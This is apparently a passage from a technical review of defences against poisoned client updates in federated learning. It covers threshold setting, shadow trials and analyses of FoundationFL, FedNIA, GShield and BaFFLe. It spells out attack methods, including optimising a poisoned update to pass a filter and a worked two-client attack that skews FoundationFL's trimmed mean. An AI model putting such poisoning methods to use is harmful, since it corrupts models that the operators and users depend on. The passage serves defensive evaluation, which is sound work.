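Each round in these tests included 10 of 100 clients. With 10, 20 or 30 attackers among the 100, the chance that a round has none is 33%, 10% or 2%. If the filter accepted 60% of honest updates in rounds without attackers and all of them in other rounds, the average acceptance rates would be about 85%, 95% and 99%, close to the published figures. In a cohort of 1,000, one attacker with a score of 0.10 lowers the mean by less than 0.001, so the filter would still reject about 40% of honest updates. Acceptance rates measured under heavy attack therefore can't predict the share of honest updates that the filter would reject in a large deployment.

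### Adding attacks and setting the threshold

The known attacks should include random noise, reversed updates, false labels and backdoors, with and without scaling. The operator should run each with one attacker per 1,000 clients, and again with a much larger share of attackers to represent a newly launched model for a small language. It should record the final model's accuracy and the backdoor's success rate as well as the detection rate, because a missed update may be too weak to matter, but a few missed backdoors may be enough to compromise the model.

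For the custom attack, the operator should assume that the attacker knows the scoring rule and has examples similar to the trusted set. The attacker then looks for the update g that solves

maximise harm(g) subject to score(g) ≥ τ

where τ is the threshold. Against an accuracy filter, a malicious client can keep training its poisoned model on ordinary examples until it passes. This test can reveal weaknesses that the others miss, such as FLTrust's collapse with an unbalanced Fashion-MNIST set.

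The operator should set the threshold τ from the honest scores. With 10,000 scores and a tolerance of 0.1%, τ falls between the tenth and eleventh lowest. The operator repeats this for each group and uses the lowest result, so that no group loses more than 0.1% of its updates. A threshold for accuracy also has to change during training, because a score that is normal in round 10 would be suspiciously low in round 500.

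If harmful attacks pass at this threshold, the operator could raise it, but should first work out how many more honest updates a higher threshold would reject for each extra attacker caught. If that number is too high, the set or the scoring rule needs improving.

### Running the filter without letting it reject anything

Simulated clients never match real ones exactly, so the next test uses real updates. The server scores every update and notes which ones it would have rejected, but still combines them all. It keeps only totals for each group, for the privacy reasons discussed earlier. The trial reduces clients' privacy as much as the working filter would, and an operator that uses secure aggregation would have to run it in a trusted execution environment.

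When few clients are malicious, the server can estimate how many honest updates the filter would reject without knowing which clients are malicious. For example, if the filter would reject 5% of updates and at most 0.1% of clients are malicious, at least 4.9% of all updates are honest ones it would reject. To measure how many harmful updates the filter catches, the operator can submit some from its own test devices and leave them out of the average.

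The server can also keep a second running total that excludes the rejected updates, and use it to produce a filtered model each round. Phones can then test the filtered and unfiltered models on local examples. If the filtered model does worse in Finnish, the filter is probably removing useful Finnish updates.

However, this trial can't show what happens after months of filtering. Once the server starts rejecting a group's updates, the model learns less from that group, and its members' later updates may then differ even more from the server's. An operator can check for this by training a separate copy of the model with the filter on, or by first using the filter in only a small share of rounds.

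The trial also provides a baseline for later monitoring. With an expected rejection rate of 0.1%, a cohort of 1,000 should lose about one update per round, which is too few to judge from a single round. Over 100 rounds the expected total is 100, with a standard deviation of about 10 if rejections are independent, so 150 would be a clear warning. The operator can write down rules such as these before launch:

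- Refresh the set at the times already planned, or earlier if a group's rejections stay well above the baseline.
- Stop filtering a group when tests on phones show that the unfiltered model serves it better.
- Switch the whole filter off if someone has altered the set or if its source turns out to be poisoned.

Attackers could try to exploit the second rule by sending bad updates through Finnish phones until the operator stops filtering Finnish clients. The operator should therefore keep the limit on update length in place whenever the filter is off, and investigate the accounts behind the rejections before changing anything.

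### Comparing sources like for like

An operator can compare several candidate sets by repeating the simulation with each one. The clients, their data, the attacks, the scoring rule, the number of examples and the random seeds should stay the same, so that only the source of the trusted set changes.

Suppose a validation set of generated examples catches 90% of attackers and a set of volunteers' examples catches 80%, but the generated set also rejects 5% of honest updates and the volunteers' set only 0.1%. The generated set may catch more attackers only because its threshold is stricter. The operator should adjust each threshold until both sets accept the same share of honest updates, and then compare how many attackers they catch.

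Two baselines make the results easier to interpret. The first uses a validation set drawn from the simulated clients' own distribution, which shows how well the scoring rule could work with nearly ideal data. The second uses no trusted set and only limits the length of updates. If a source does no better than the length limit, its data isn't worth collecting.

Some of the experiments described earlier come close to this design. Shestakov and colleagues kept their scoring rule and changed the size, colour and class coverage of the images. Alharbi and colleagues replaced generated pictures with real ones. But many papers compare whole defences. SafeFL and FLTrust, for example, differ in both their examples and how they score clients, so when SafeFL beats FLTrust, the result doesn't show that distilled examples are better than real ones. The tests by Zafar and colleagues don't isolate the effect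 of the data source either, because none of the rival methods uses a trusted set.

### If no source passes

An operator without a usable trusted set can still limit the length of updates. Some proposed defences replace the clean set with another assumption, and these need the same acceptance test.

Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues, in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, presented FoundationFL in 2025. Its server makes synthetic updates by copying one of the clients'. For each parameter, it finds the largest and smallest values that any client sent, which gives two extreme vectors, g_max and g_min. It scores client i by

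sᵢ = min(‖gᵢ − g_max‖, ‖gᵢ − g_min‖)

and selects the client with the highest score, whose update is farthest from both extremes. With n clients, it adds n/2 copies of that update and then applies the median or trimmed mean to the enlarged collection. The copies make the collection more uniform, which leaves outliers with less influence.

With 20 of 100 clients malicious on MNIST, trimmed mean alone had an error rate of 0.27 under the Trim attack. FoundationFL reduced it to 0.05, the same as plain averaging without an attack. FoundationFL's error stayed at or below 0.12 with 45% malicious clients, but reached 0.64 in one test with 50%. Fang and colleagues also kept the trimmed mean but replaced the copies with random updates that had the same mean and spread as the clients' updates. The error rate under the Trim attack rose to 0.91, so the choice of synthetic updates matters.

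FoundationFL assumes that most clients are honest and that the update farthest from the extremes is a good one. An attacker with two clients could break the second assumption. Suppose eight honest clients send 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4 for a one-parameter model, and the attacker's clients send −19 and −9. The extremes are −19 and 1.4, and −9 is the value farthest from both, so the server adds five copies of it. A trimmed mean that drops the two largest and two smallest values would give 0.9 without the copies, but gives −3.6 with them. If the server uses the median instead, the result falls only from 0.95 to 0.6.

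The published tests include several adaptive attacks, but none that places one client at an extreme to get another selected. The convergence proof doesn't cover this case either, because it assumes the server makes its synthetic updates from clean data. A limit on update length would reduce the damage. Even without attackers, copying could make a client's influence much harder to hide with differential privacy, because one client in a cohort of 1,000 would count 501 times before trimming.

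*FedNIA* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif, 2025) tests client models with random noise instead of the trusted examples other defences use. The server feeds 100 noise inputs to the global model and to every client's model, and records each neuron's average activation (output). It then trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, on the global model's activations. If the autoencoder reconstructs a client's activations badly, that client's model behaves differently from the global one. The server rejects clients whose reconstruction error is more than two standard deviations above the mean.

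In tests with 50 clients, up to 20% of them malicious, FedNIA ranked first overall against false labels, corrupted examples and backdoors on three image datasets. There was no statistically clear difference between FedNIA and a defence based on the geometric median on backdoors, or between FedNIA and a defence called FLAME on false labels. The "adaptive" attackers in another test didn't know what defence the server used, so they were weaker than the attacker in the acceptance test above.

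FedNIA assumes that the current global model is sound and most clients are honest. Its threshold also limits what it can catch. By Cantelli's inequality, which Hallaji and colleagues use to justify the threshold, the share of clients at least λ standard deviations above the mean can't exceed

1 / (1 + λ²)

which is 20% for λ = 2. If 30% of clients were malicious, at least a third of them would pass in every round, and if their errors were all alike, every one would pass. With few attackers, the problem is false rejections. If honest errors followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% would exceed the threshold, and a cohort of 1,000 would lose about 23 honest updates to catch one attacker. Hallaji and colleagues tested λ = 1, 2 and 3 and found the expected trade-off, with fewer false alarms but more missed attackers as λ increased.

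*GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) has the server learn what honest updates look like during the first 5 to 15 rounds. In each of these rounds, the server compares the clients' last-layer gradients by cosine similarity, splits the clients into two clusters and keeps the larger, denser one. It averages the mean and standard deviation of that cluster's similarities over these rounds to get μ and σ. In later rounds, it accepts a client with similarity score s only if |s − μ|/σ is below a chosen limit.

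Instead of using a clean set, GShield assumes that no attackers take part in the opening rounds. Sameera and colleagues tested it against clients that relabel one class as another, and measured the share of examples of the attacked class that the final model still recognised. On network traffic data, with 25% of clients malicious after five safe rounds, the model recognised 76.8%, compared with less than 1% for four other defences. The advantage was much smaller on Fashion-MNIST, at 92.3% for GShield and 80.5% to 88.8% for the other defences. A longer safe period didn't always help, since 15 rounds gave only 62.3% on the network data.

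An operator could make the assumption more plausible by admitting only trusted clients at first, as with SafeFL. But the clustering always produces two groups, so GShield leaves some clients out of its profile even when everyone is honest. If those clients have unusual data, the server will probably keep rejecting similar clients. The profile also stays fixed while the model changes, so it can go out of date, as a trusted set can.

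FoundationFL, FedNIA and GShield all need access to individual updates. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by asking clients to check the combined model on their own data. After each round, the server sends the new model and several recently accepted ones to a group of clients. Each client compares the models' error rates for each class and votes against the new model if the change looks unusual. If enough clients vote against it, the server discards the round's update. Andreina and colleagues report that this detected every backdoor attack in their main tests on CIFAR-10 and handwritten characters, with a false positive rate below 5%.

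BaFFLe assumes that the earlier models were clean, and that enough voters are honest and hold data that reveals the damage. It works with secure aggregation and lets clients with unusual data take part in the decision, but it can't identify the attacker, who can try again in a later round. A false alarm also makes the server discard every update in the round. If the server wrongly discarded 5% of rounds with 1,000 clients each, it would lose an average of 50 honest updates per round, as many as it would lose with a filter that accepts 95% of honest updates.
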